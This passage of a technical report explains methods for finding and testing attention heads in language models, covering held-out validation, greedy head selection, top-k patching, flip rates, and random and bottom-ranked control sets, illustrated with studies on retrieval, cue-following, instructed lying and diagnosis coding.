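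The bottom of the list is harder to interpret. It contains heads that work against the model's answer, but it can also contain heads like the third one in the table, which support the answer and have an even larger effect elsewhere. Heads that do nothing score near zero and fall in the middle of the list. This is why removing a large bottom-ranked set also destroyed the model's preference in Saha Roy's experiments. The subtraction also assumes that a general effect is equally strong at both kinds of position, which may not hold when the model is confident at one and has no preference at the other.

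Subtracting a head's effect on control tasks removes only the effects that those tasks share with the task being studied. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, looked for heads that copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. They subtracted each head's average effect on three control tasks: naming the website's category, explaining the abbreviation "IP", and simple arithmetic. They then selected 20 heads from those whose remaining score was positive. In all five models, a classifier trained to detect retrieval from those heads' outputs flagged every prompt that asked the retrieval question without supplying a record. The selected heads evidently carried information about the wording of the question, which none of the three controls had reproduced. A further filter fixed the problem in three Qwen models but not in two Gemma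 models.

### Discovery, validation and held-out examples

Among heads with similar true effects, those with favourable measurement errors rank higher. Their scores will tend to fall on new examples. This problem, known as the winner's curse, affects any contest with many entrants. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measures it in language model leaderboards by ranking the models on a random half of the tasks and scoring the winners on the other half, so that luck in the ranking doesn't raise their scores.

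Choosing k creates the same bias again. A researcher who tries eight set sizes and reports the best has also selected for luck, as has one who does this with token positions, metrics or kinds of patch. Gandikota and colleagues dealt with this by using three separate groups of examples.

1. On 200 discovery pairs, they patched the heads one at a time and ranked them.
2. On 100 validation pairs, they patched the top k heads together for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. A rule fixed in advance selected the smallest k that changed the answer as predicted in at least 80% of cases, or the best k if none reached 80%.
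3. On 500 held-out pairs, they ran the chosen set once and reported the result.

For the heads that locate the right panel, the rule selected k = 16. When they patched only the heads' queries, it selected k = 8, and adding more heads made the result worse, so a larger set would not have been a safe default. The query patch worked in 83.5% of validation cases and 81.0% of held-out cases. A similar patch to the heads' keys, the vectors that queries match against, worked in 85.0% and 83.1%. Selection bias would cause drops in this direction, but both are within the margins of error. The ranking used 200 pairs and the effects were strong, so luck contributed little to the validation scores.

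In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similarly stable ranking from far fewer examples. They studied Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without long reasoning. After training the models to solve problems with the reasoning switched off, they copied one head's output at a time from the trained model into the original model as both read the same text. A head's score was the share of the training-induced shift in the model's internal activations that copying its output reproduced. They ranked the heads on 30 responses and checked the ranking on 60 others. The top three heads kept their order in all three model sizes. The top head's scores were 44%, 37% and 54% on the first group, and 44%, 37% and 56% on the second. Because the scores measure only internal activations, they show that the ranking is reproducible but not that the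 heads change the answer.

Held-out examples usually resemble the discovery examples closely, so holding out a whole type of prompt is a stricter test. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines heads that lead models to follow misleading cues, such as a suggested wrong answer or an irrelevant fact. It ranks the heads on three types of cue and patches the top eight on the fourth. Recovery on the unseen type was 0.81 to 0.98 in Llama and 0.60 to 0.75 in Gemma-9B. This suggests that the types share heads, since a ranking from the other three should have failed if each type had its own.

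### What a stable ranking leaves open

Saha Roy ranked and tested the heads on the same 100 records of the model's reasoning, so the main results had no held-out set. Instead, Saha Roy split the patients at random into two halves, ranked the heads separately on each, and repeated this 200 times. The two rankings typically shared seven or eight of their top eight heads and 35 to 38 of their top 40, so it is unlikely that a few unusual patients determined the list.

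Rankings from much smaller samples were less reliable. A typical summary contained only 19 first-letter decisions. Eight heads chosen from those decisions alone restored less of the model's preference when patched into another patient's summary than eight chosen from all the summaries (0.45 against 0.67), even though the test used the same decisions the small-sample ranking had been fitted to.

Split-half agreement only measures how much a ranking depends on which examples were sampled. Both halves use the same prompts, metric and scoring method, so a bias in any of those affects them equally. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares the effect of sampling with the effect of changing the setup in Qwen3-VL-8B. Random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of the top 100 heads. Changing the collection of images left a median of 84 in common, changing the type of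 question left 55, and changing which tokens' attention the score measured left 49. A researcher who used only one of these setups would have seen near-perfect stability and could have concluded that the model has one definite set of visual heads.

Small undocumented choices can also change which heads are selected. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) reports that rebuilding a stored set of ten heads from the paper's own description of its method recovered three of them. The stored set came from an earlier labelling procedure and a different reference layer, and correcting the reference layer alone raised the overlap to seven. Fixing the set before the test therefore means recording the scoring procedure as well as the names of the heads.

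### Heads that matter only together

A fixed ranking, exact or estimated, scores each head with all the others intact, so it can miss combinations of heads like those in the toy circuits. Greedy joint selection instead adds heads one at a time and rescores the remaining candidates after each choice.

Suppose that removing head A alone lowers the margin by 3.0, removing C alone lowers it by 1.0, and removing B alone lowers it by 0.2, because B is a backup that does little while A is working. Once A is gone, removing B lowers the margin by another 2.0, and removing C lowers it by another 1.0. A fixed ranking puts C second, and removing A and C lowers the margin by 4.0. Greedy selection picks B second, and removing A and B lowers the margin by 5.0.

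Kadir and colleagues ran both kinds of search on the retrieval task. If L(S) is the average loss in the log-probability of the correct answer when the model runs without the set S, each greedy step adds the head h with the largest

gain = L(S ∪ {h}) − L(S)

They chose heads one at a time from the 30 with the largest individual effects, stopping after ten heads, or earlier if a step gained less than 5% of what the first head had gained. Ten steps require at most 255 evaluations of a set, far fewer than testing every combination would require.

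In each of the five models, the greedy set shared only three to five heads with the 20 chosen from individual scores, yet the paper describes the two sets as equally damaging to remove. Kadir and colleagues take this as evidence that the underlying signal doesn't depend on the search method. It is also a reason not to call either set "the" retrieval heads. Redundancy among heads may not explain all of the difference between the sets, because the greedy search used only damage from removal, while the other selection combined removal and recovery scores.

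Greedy selection can miss relevant heads too. Removing only one head of a perfect OR gate does no damage, so neither head would get into a pool of candidates chosen by individual effects. Even a search over all heads would have no basis for selecting the first of the two. It would also leave out the second head of an AND gate, because removing that head does no further damage once the first is gone. The method works best for partial backups like B, which become important after the search has removed a stronger head.

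Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, build redundancy into the definition of the set. Their minimum sufficient head circuit is the smallest set H with the following property: after removing all of H from the model, putting back any K of its heads raises performance to at least

threshold = baseline + ε × (full performance − baseline)

Chowdhary and colleagues used K = 10 and ε = 0.25. On a task of telling correct sums from incorrect ones, Gemma-9B scored 0.99 intact and 0.55 without its most important layers, which gives a threshold of 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.44 = 0.66. Any ten heads satisfy this condition, because putting all ten back restores the full model. The definition therefore also depends on another property they list, that the model must do poorly without H.

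Their search first removes blocks of five neighbouring layers to find the quarter of layers that matter most, and takes all the heads in those layers as candidates. It then puts back ten random subsets, each containing half the candidates, and checks the one that performs worst. If that subset falls short of the threshold, the search discards its heads; otherwise it tries subsets half as large, until it reaches size K. Random subsets can reveal combinations that ranking heads one at a time misses, but the search may discard a useful head because a head it works with was not in the same draw.

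"Sufficient" has a different meaning here than in either of the earlier tests. The rest of the model stays in place, as in patching, but no donor run supplies new values. The performance score is the accuracy of a simple classifier applied to the last layer's activations, so it measures whether the information is present there, not whether the model uses it in its answers.

The search returned somewhat different heads in each of 20 trials. Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that each task may have several equivalent circuits, which is plausible given the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. But the variation could also come from the search, which is random and used batches of only 50 examples per task. Rerunning it on one fixed batch, and then on different batches with the same random draws, would help separate real redundancy from noise in the search.

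## Testing whether the top-k heads flip the output

With a fixed ranking, the researcher can patch the top heads together to test whether this changes the model's answer and, if so, how many heads are needed to change it.

1. Choose pairs of prompts for which the donor run and the target run give different answers, so that a flip is possible.
2. For a given k, overwrite the outputs of the k highest-ranked heads with the donor's values, all in the same target run.
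3. Record the new margin and the new top answer for each pair, then compute the average recovery and the flip rate.
4. Raise k and repeat, using k randomly drawn heads as a comparison.
5. Plot recovery and flip rate against k.

A joint patch can cover several token positions. Wessel replaced each head's output at the position where that head's stage of the computation takes place. Patching outputs also keeps the count of patched heads accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads share keys and values in groups of four, so patching one shared key changes four heads at once.

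### How much recovery a flip needs

If R is the recovery and m_T and m_D are the target and donor margins, the patched margin is m_T + R(m_D − m_T). The answer flips when this is above zero, which means

R > −m_T / (m_D − m_T)

With the running example's margins of +6.0 and −2.7, the threshold is 0.31. It is higher when the target run's margin is larger relative to the donor run's, and it is 0.5 when the two margins are equal in size. The formula assumes two possible answers. With more options, the donor's answer has to score higher than all the others, which may take more recovery.

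Suppose the four highest-ranked heads add 1.5, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 to the margin and don't interact.

| k | Patched margin | Recovery | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.7 | 0.00 | Rome |
| 1 | −1.2 | 0.17 | Rome |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.29 | Rome |
| 3 | +0.4 | 0.36 | Paris |
| 4 | +0.8 | 0.40 | Paris |

Recovery rises gradually as k increases, but the answer changes at k = 3, even though the third head contributes less than either of the first two.

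The flip rate is the share of pairs in which recovery exceeds that pair's threshold. Two sets of heads with similar recovery can therefore have very different flip rates. In this example, every pair has the margins above, so every threshold is 0.31.

| Set of heads | Recovery on each pair | Average recovery | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 on all pairs | 0.33 | 100% |
| B | 0.29 on all pairs | 0.29 | 0% |
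| C | 0.66 on half, 0 on the other half | 0.33 | 50% |

Sets A and B move the margin almost equally well. Set C has the same average as A but works on only half the prompts, which the average doesn't show.

Papers also use different names for these quantities. *Many Biases, One Circuit* uses "recovery" to mean the share of changed answers that a patch changes back, which is a flip rate in this report's terms.

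### What the shape of the curve suggests

A steep early rise followed by a plateau suggests that a few heads carry most of the information. Even a single head can have a large effect. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until a persuasive passage argues for a wrong option. They copied one component's output at a time from a run with a neutral sentence into the run with the persuasive passage. In Llama-3, patching a single head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct option by an average of 47 percentage points, while patching most other components had almost no effect. This average doesn't determine the flip rate, because it could come from a moderate change on every question or a complete change on about half of them.

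Gandikota and colleagues found that patching the 16 heads that locate the right panel changed the answer to the letter they had predicted in 85.9% of cases. Patching random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1%.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* gives two points on the curve for each of four models. The test cases are questions where a misleading cue changed the model's answer from the correct option to the wrong one the cue suggested. The donor run uses the same question without the cue.

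| Model | Flips undone by top 8 heads | Flips undone by top 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Llama's curve is nearly flat after eight heads, although a fifth of the flips used to test the heads were also used to select them. In Qwen-2.5-14B, 42% of the flips remain even with 16 heads, and the paper describes the effect as spread over more heads. Two points are too few to show where each curve first rises, so Llama might have reached 90% with two or three heads.

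Heads added after a plateau may still be relevant, because they may carry the same information as the earlier ones, like the second input to an OR gate. Patching heads 9 to 16 without the top eight would help to test this, since a large effect would indicate redundancy. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports a complete plateau in Ouro, a looped transformer, which passes its input through the same layers several times. Replacing the queries of some heads broke 249 of the model's 251 correct answers. Restoring the outputs of 16 selected heads recovered all 249, as many as restoring all 48 affected heads.

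A slow rise in the flip rate as k increases suggests that many heads each contribute a little. A poor ranking that mixes important heads with irrelevant ones can also cause a slow rise, so it is worth checking the ranking before concluding that a behaviour is widely distributed.

The recovery curve helps distinguish two common explanations for a sudden jump in the flip rate. If recovery rises steadily while the flip rate jumps, the heads' effects are probably adding up until they cross the threshold, as in the Paris example. If recovery also stays near zero and then jumps, the heads probably depend on one another, like the inputs to an AND gate.

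### A full curve for lying

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, tested every k from 1 to 30. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether statements were true or false, with an instruction either to be honest or to lie. They patched average activations from the lying runs into the honest runs, using 20 instructions to lie and up to 100 examples of each. Most heads had little or no effect on their own, and the strongest were in layers 13 to 15. When they patched the top heads together, a handful produced most of the effect on the output, while equal numbers of random heads produced almost none.

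Yang and colleagues mainly study how the model represents truth. In each layer, they computed the direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. This direction is almost the same in early layers whether the model is honest or lying, but in later layers of the lying runs it rotates until it points nearly the opposite way. Patching the top heads made the direction rotate in the honest runs too, and both the rotation and the change in output grew with k. Because the same patch changes both, the experiment only suggests a common cause, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that the rotation causes the lies.

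The experiment also doesn't show how many answers changed. It measures behaviour as the change in the margin divided by the margin before patching. If the margin for the truthful answer falls from +4 to +1, the score is 0.75 but the model still tells the truth. It lies only when the score passes 1. The difference between a smaller margin and a flipped answer matters more here because the donor values are averages. If an average includes lying runs on both true and false statements, the specific answers may largely cancel out. Patching it in could then erase a head's information about the statement without adding a signal for the false answer. The curve is good evidence that a few heads strongly affect the answer, but a flip rate would be better evidence that they can make the model lie.

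### What splitting the set adds

Patching the top-k heads together gives one result for the whole set, even if only some of the heads matter. Testing subsets separately can show which ones matter.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* divides its heads into readers and writers. At the position where the model answers, a reader's strongest attention falls most often on the letter of the option that the cue suggests. A writer is a head that undoes many flips when patched but usually attends most strongly to something else.

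One experiment used the Llama-3.1-8B base model, which rarely answers correctly in a chat format, so a cue has few correct answers to change. Adding eight ordinary dialogue turns or three multiple-choice examples before the question made the model answer more questions correctly and also follow misleading cues. The researchers then patched three readers and three writers, together and separately, with their outputs from the same prompt without the cue.

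| Heads patched | Flips undone after dialogue turns (of 122) | Flips undone after examples (of 186) |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 53% | 60% |
| Three writers | 48% | 54% |
| Three readers | 2% | 3% |
| Six random heads, average | 2% | 1% |

Patching the writer heads alone produces about nine-tenths of the effect, while patching the reader heads does little more than patching random heads. Patching all six heads undoes more than half of the flips, but it would be misleading to imply that all six are needed. The writer heads score high partly by definition, since a head counts as a writer if patching it undoes flips. The reader heads' low score is more informative because it shows that attending to the cue was not enough to make a head control the answer.

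In Llama, the order of the layers rules out most of the chain that the names suggest, in which readers pick up the cue and pass it to writers. Information only moves to later layers within a forward pass. The readers are in layers 16, 18 and 20, and the writers are in layers 15, 15 and 17, so only the layer-16 reader could pass the cue to a writer.

The researchers tested the chain directly in one model, Gemma-2-2b. Patching three early readers undid 17 of 76 flips, but only 1 when the researchers held the writers at their values with the cue present. The readers' effect therefore seems to pass through the writers. However, patching three random heads from the same part of the model undid 10 flips, and 3 with the writers held fixed. The writers pass on information from other heads too, so this is weak evidence for a dedicated reader-to-writer route.

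Patching more heads can undo fewer flips. On trivia questions that Llama answered in its own words, patching the whole circuit undid 4 of the 56 flips, while patching only the writer heads undid 10, though these are small numbers.

The evidence for the writer heads themselves is better. The strongest in Llama, head 24 of layer 17, is also the head that Sun and colleagues identified in the model's predecessor using persuasive passages. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, later patched the known circuit in models they had trained to ignore cues. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads. The test is demanding because the set of heads was known before the new models existed. Gupta and colleagues also warn that the answer implied by the first token differed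 from the generated answer on up to a fifth of prompts, so a flip rate can depend on how researchers read the answer.

Researchers can also test separately which tokens a head attends to and what it copies from them. Sun and colleagues transferred only the attention pattern of the layer-17 head, leaving its value vectors unchanged. This raised the probability of the correct option by 42 points, close to the 47 points from patching the head's full output. Persuasion therefore affects this head mainly by shifting its attention to a different option.

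Gandikota and colleagues patched queries and keys separately and together. Patching the queries transferred the shape the donor's question asked about, and patching the keys transferred the donor image's arrangement of shapes. In 95.0% of cases, patching both transferred the location the donor run had worked out. Each outcome led to a different answer letter, so the researchers could tell from the letter which information had moved.

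### The claim about even and odd heads

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model was always wrong when the prompt had the form "Q: Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11? A:" and always right when the same question ended in "Answer:" with no "Q:" before it. Sandoval then transferred attention activity from the working prompt to the failing one. This corrected the answer in all 1,000 runs when done in layer 10, but never when done in layer 9 or 11.

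Sandoval then tested subsets of layer 10's 32 heads. Any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads reportedly corrected the answer every time, and seven or fewer never did. No combination of odd-numbered heads worked. Sandoval concludes that transformers divide work between even and odd heads, with the even ones handling numerical comparison.

The search was probably much less complete than the paper's description implies. The paper describes testing every combination of 1 to 16 heads within each group, with 50 trials per combination. That makes 131,070 combinations and about 6.6 million trials, but the paper reports a total of more than 3,000 trials and a running time of four to five hours. Running 6.6 million trials in five hours would require more than 360 answers per second, with the model processing one prompt at a time.

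Repeating the trials also adds little evidence, because Sandoval used a temperature of 0. At that setting the model chooses the highest-scoring token each time, so the same prompt should give the same answer on every run. A thousand successes on one prompt are therefore close to a single observation, and the paper's confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% does not measure how often the repair would work on other questions.

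It is also unclear what Sandoval transplanted. The paper describes the intervention both as replacing attention patterns, which changes which tokens the heads attend to, and as replacing attention outputs, which also changes the information the heads output. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, applying these two interventions to the same 16 heads usually led to different answers. According to Sandoval's technical specification, the code replaced attention weights at matching position numbers. But the "Q:" at the start of the failing prompt shifts the rest of the question, so the same position number refers to different words in the two prompts.

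Several of the paper's statements contradict each other. According to one part of the introduction, the repair needs all 32 heads, but according to another, eight are enough. One figure shows single even-numbered heads succeeding, while a table lists a 0% success rate for single heads. An appendix presents the "Q: … A:" prompt as the one that always works.

A single prompt can only switch from one answer to the other, so a sharp threshold is not surprising. It is much harder to explain why any eight even-numbered heads would work when no seven do. If the heads' contributions simply add up, the eight weakest must together exceed a threshold that the seven strongest fail to reach. If the 16 contributions are evenly spaced, each must be within about 12% of the average. Other studies typically find a few strong heads and many weak ones.

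The architecture doesn't give even-numbered heads a special role either. Each layer sums its heads' outputs, and each group of four heads that shares keys and values contains two even and two odd heads. If the heads that could repair the answer were a random half of the 32, they would be all even or all odd about one time in 300 million. Training might have produced this pattern for an unknown reason, but an indexing error in the patching code seems at least as likely. Huang's check that a hook changes only the intended head would be a good first test.

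The evidence also covers very few cases. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers, and only two of them produced the error in the "Q: … A:" format. The intervention corrected 9.8 versus 9.11 but failed on 10.9 versus 10.11. Sandoval nevertheless counts four of the five pairs as successes. He tested the even-odd division only in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and says that broader validation is needed. The writer heads in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, which come from the same model family, are numbered 24, 8 and 11 within their layers. Because that task is different, the mix of even and odd numbers doesn't refute the claim about decimals, but it doesn't support a general even-odd division either.

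At most, the results suggest that attention in layer 10 affects the answer to one question in one model. A replication should use many pairs of numbers and several models, and draw subsets at random from all 32 heads.

### When k is too small

A patch that changes no answers may have missed the relevant heads or included too few of them. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, shows that a small k can easily give a false negative. Retrieval heads copy information from much earlier in a text. Bayram tested them by hiding a random five-character passphrase in a long passage and asking each model to repeat it. Before any intervention, the models did this with 100% accuracy.

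Bayram partially ablated the selected heads rather than patching them from a donor run. In each head, Bayram zeroed the one-eighth of the dimensions most useful for tracking position over long distances. Selecting more of the detected retrieval heads had the following effect on accuracy.

| Model | Retrieval heads changed | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30 of 101 | 4.5 |
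| Qwen2.5-14B | 51 of 101 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 101 of 101 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 of 97 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 60 of 97 | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 of 97 | 69.0 |

A researcher who stopped at 30 heads would have concluded that Mistral doesn't depend on these dimensions. Testing heads one at a time would have been even less informative. In another model, OLMo-2, intervening on any one of the top 30 heads left accuracy at 100%.

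This can also happen with donor patches, because the output flips only when recovery reaches a threshold. If every pair needs a recovery of 0.31 and a set of heads provides 0.25, the flip rate is zero even though the patch has produced most of the recovery needed. Plotting recovery alongside the flip rate would show this partial effect, which accuracy on an easy task hides.

The same k can also cover different shares of the retrieval heads in different models. Thirty heads were about 30% of the retrieval heads that Bayram detected in Qwen2.5-14B, but would have been two-thirds of the 45 detected in Gemma-2-9B. Comparing the models at k = 30 could therefore make Gemma look more dependent on its retrieval heads because the test covered a larger share of them. Bayram instead compared models at 50% of each model's detected retrieval heads, and accuracy fell in all five models.

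Coverage is only meaningful if the list contains the right heads. Bayram's original ranking used the token that each head attended to most just before the answer. A stricter method measured attention to the passphrase while the model was writing it. Intervening on half of Mistral's heads from the original list lowered accuracy by 20.5 points, but intervening on the same number from the stricter list lowered it by 100 points. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap is large enough to show that a poor ranking can make the effect look small.

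Before reporting a negative result, a researcher should raise k until it covers the whole candidate list. Patching the entire residual stream at the chosen position also helps, because it tests whether the answer can flip there at all. If that patch flips the answer but patching every head on the list doesn't, the information probably travels through heads or MLPs that the ranking missed.

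## Comparing the top set with random and bottom-ranked sets

If patching the top eight heads flips the model's answer, patching eight other heads might flip it too. Any patch disturbs the model, and a large enough patch copies so much of the donor run that the choice of heads no longer matters. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with other sets of the same size. They use random sets to test whether patching any eight heads would have worked, and bottom-ranked sets to test whether the ranking is informative, because a useless ranking would leave equally good heads at both ends.

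### Drawing a comparable random set

A random set should have as many heads as the top set, since a larger patch copies more of the donor run. Matching the layers as well makes the test stricter. In the study of diagnosis codes, Saha Roy matched random sets to the top set by number of heads. Of the top 40 heads for the first letter of a code, two are in the first 24 layers of Qwen3-14B and 38 are in the last 16. Forty heads drawn at random from the whole model would include about 24 from the first 24 layers. If the top set does better than such a random set, part of the reason may be that late layers matter more at that position, regardless of which heads are chosen.

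Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the top set can considerably shrink an apparent effect. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, random heads from the same part of Gemma-2-2b undid more than half as many flips as the early reader heads did.

The researcher also has to decide whether a random set may include some of the selected heads. Drawing from all the heads fits the null hypothesis that the top set is an ordinary random draw. Excluding the selected heads tests whether other heads in the model can do the same job, but it also makes the top set more likely to outperform the control, because the control can no longer include the strongest heads. The choice hardly matters for eight heads out of 1,600, where a random set of eight shares an average of only 0.04 heads with the top eight, but it matters more for eight heads out of a single layer of 32, where the average overlap is two.

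Heads also differ in how much their outputs change between the two runs. Replacing a head's r_target with r_donor shifts the residual stream by W_O(r_donor − r_target). If this shift is large for the top heads and small for most random ones, the top set might outperform random sets only because its patch disturbs the model more. A researcher can check this by pairing each selected head with an unselected head from a nearby layer whose shift has a similar length, though such heads may be few and may be important themselves. A researcher can also keep the selected heads and change what the patch writes into them, but this tests the donor's content rather than the choice of heads.

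### How many random sets to draw

Suppose a researcher draws B random sets, and b of them do at least as well as the top set. The permutation p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

The added 1 counts the top set itself. Under the null hypothesis, the top set is another draw from the same pool, so each of the 1 + B sets is equally likely to rank first. Without the added 1, a researcher whose top set beat all of three random sets would report a p-value of zero.

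The number of draws puts a floor under the p-value, which the top set reaches when it beats every random set.

| Random sets drawn | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 63 | 1/64, or about 0.016 |
| 255 | 1/256, or about 0.004 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

Three random sets therefore can't give a significant result, however poorly they perform. A researcher who runs several tests, for example at several values of k, also needs more draws. Holm's correction compares the smallest of n p-values with 0.05/n, the next smallest with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on. With four tests the first threshold is 0.0125, which is below the smallest p-value that 63 draws can give, so no result could be significant.

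The p-value is valid only on held-out examples. On the examples used for the ranking, the top set would beat nearly every random set even if no head had a real effect, because its heads were chosen for scoring high on those same examples (the winner's curse).

Saha Roy reports the number of records, out of 100, in which the top set beats random heads. A high count shows that the advantage holds across patients, but it doesn't show how often a different random set would have done well, which the permutation p-value measures. Testing many random sets on a few prompts can show how often a random set does well, but not whether the advantage holds across prompts, so a good report needs many prompts and many random sets.

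### Important heads in a random set

A random set will sometimes contain important heads by chance. If m of a model's N heads are important, a random set of k heads contains on average

k × m / N

of them. Take the 40 highest-ranked of Qwen3-14B's 1,600 heads as the important ones. A random set of eight contains 8 × 40 / 1,600 = 0.2 of them on average, and about 82% of such sets contain none. A random set of 100 contains 2.5, and only about 7% of such sets contain none. The random baseline should therefore rise slowly with k, even when the experiment is working correctly.

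Drawing from a narrower pool raises the baseline. The last 16 layers have 640 heads, 38 of them in the top 40, so by the same formula, eight heads drawn at random from those layers include about 0.5 important heads on average. That is more than twice the average for a draw from the whole model, but a typical set still contains none or one.

Baselines also vary between models. When the decision was between two similar codes, 40 random heads gave a recovery of 0.015 in Qwen3-14B and 0.107 in SmolLM3-3B, a much smaller model. One likely reason is that 40 heads are a larger share of the smaller model's heads. Comparing the two models' top sets without their baselines would somewhat overstate how much the smaller model's top heads differ from random ones.

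### The results for diagnosis codes

Saha Roy's main experiment compares top, random and bottom-ranked sets at five sizes. In the task described here, the model chooses a code's first letter, which sets its chapter, or broad clinical area. Necessity is the share of the margin that mean-ablation removes. It goes above 1 when the margin turns negative, which means the other letters together become more likely than the original one.

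Saha Roy measured recovery on pairs of patients, a donor and a target. The target run came from the next patient in the collection, at a point where the model had written a different first letter. Saha Roy put the donor's last input token and the chosen heads' outputs into this run, then measured the margin for the donor's letter. Before the patch, the median margin for that letter was −8.7 nats. Copying the outputs of all 1,600 heads restored the donor's margin to within measurement noise, which confirms that the patching code works. This result defines a recovery of 1.

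The top and bottom sets come from the ranking made after subtracting each head's effect at positions where there is no decision to make. All values below are medians over the 100 records.

| k | Necessity, top set | Necessity, random set | Necessity, bottom set | Records where top beat random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 92 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 95 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 97 |
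| 40 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.09 | 1.57 | 100 |

| k | Recovery, top set | Recovery, random set | Recovery, bottom set | Records where top beat random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.16 | 100 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −0.28 | 100 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.02 | −0.48 | 100 |
| 40 | 0.86 | 0.04 | −0.30 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.09 | −0.33 | 100 |

Eight random heads have no measurable effect in either test, and even 100 random heads have less effect than the top three. Choosing the random heads only from late layers would probably not change this much, because such a set would contain few important heads.

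Eight heads are probably also about enough to change the letter. The median margin was +6.0 nats in the donor runs and −8.7 in the target runs, so changing the letter typically takes a recovery of about 8.7/14.7, or 0.59. This is rough because the two medians may come from different cases. The top eight heads' recovery was between 0.56 and 0.74 for the middle 80% of records, so they would fall just short in some of them. Forty heads recover 0.86, well above the threshold. Three heads recover only 0.16, far below it, even though they beat random heads in every record, so beating random sets doesn't show that a set is enough to change the letter.

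Although these tests reused the records behind the ranking, luck couldn't plausibly explain a gap of 0.67 to 0.00, and further tests support the same conclusion. For 30 of the records, Saha Roy had the model write its reasoning again without the instruction to narrow down the list of codes before choosing. On the new text, the original top eight heads had a recovery of 0.66, compared with 0.01 for random heads, and did better in all 30 cases. Saha Roy also ranked heads for two other tasks and tested them on fresh examples. The top heads' recovery exceeded that of random heads by an average of 0.43 for labelling legal documents and 0.35 for writing code.

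### Why the bottom set is not inert

The bottom sets behave very differently from the random ones. Removing the bottom eight heads increases the margin for the model's letter by 36%. Copying their outputs into another patient's run moves that run further from the donor's letter. These heads support the alternative letters, like the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit.

The ablation result does not hold at larger set sizes. Removing the bottom 40 heads destroys 89% of the margin, about as much as removing the top 16. At k = 100, removing the top set does almost the same damage as removing the bottom set (1.60 and 1.57). A researcher who ran only the k = 100 ablation could easily conclude that the ranking was worthless.

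According to Saha Roy, the larger bottom sets include heads with large general effects, which support the chosen letter but score below zero because their effects elsewhere are even larger. The table below uses hypothetical heads to show how this produces a reversal, assuming that their effects are additive. The last column gives the margin lost when a head is removed together with those above it.

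| Head, from the bottom up | Effect at decisions | Effect at empty positions | Adjusted score | Total loss of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, opposes the letter | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Q, general effect | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| R, general effect | +0.4 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Removing P alone raises the margin by 0.5, but removing all three heads lowers it by 0.3, even though each has a negative score.

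Recovery stays between −0.16 and −0.48 at all five sizes, so it doesn't reverse in the same way. This is probably because a head with a general effect writes much the same thing in both patients' runs. Replacing one output with the other then changes little, whereas ablation removes the head's entire contribution. The patch mostly transfers what differs between the runs, and in the bottom heads that difference favours the wrong letter.

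The reversal doesn't occur for every decision. For the later characters of a code, the bottom set's necessity also rises, from −0.18 at k = 8 to 0.76 at k = 40 and 1.41 at k = 100. For the choice between a code and a similar one named earlier, it stays negative throughout, at −0.50 for k = 40 and −0.16 for k = 100. Which heads rank at the bottom depends on the decision, so a researcher can't assume either pattern without testing several sizes.

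Other results confirm that the bottom heads are active. For the first letter, 546 heads have reliably negative adjusted scores and 429 have reliably positive ones, so even the bottom 100 heads have consistent effects. The bottom 16 also attend to the chosen chapter's lines in the list of codes almost as selectively as the top 16 do, and far more selectively than random heads, so where a head attends evidently doesn't determine which answer it supports.

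A researcher who wants inert heads should instead pick those with the smallest absolute effects, measured before any subtraction. These heads are in the middle of a signed ranking. Noise determines their exact order, but the order hardly matters for a control.

Comparing the top of a signed ranking with the bottom tests whether the scores predict the direction of an effect. It also makes the top set look stronger than a comparison with a random set does. At k = 8, the top set's recovery is 0.95 above the bottom set's but only 0.67 above the random set's. Comparing the top set with heads of near-zero effect tests whether patching k unimportant heads is harmless. If it isn't, the single-head scores leave something out, such as heads that back each other up.

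### Eight heads in three hybrid models

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, ran these controls on language models that replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones. A recurrent layer keeps a running summary of the text rather than looking back at each earlier token. They studied how these hybrid models answer questions that take two steps. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model must find Alice before it can find the ball. The actual prompts use arbitrary codes and numbers in place of people and places.

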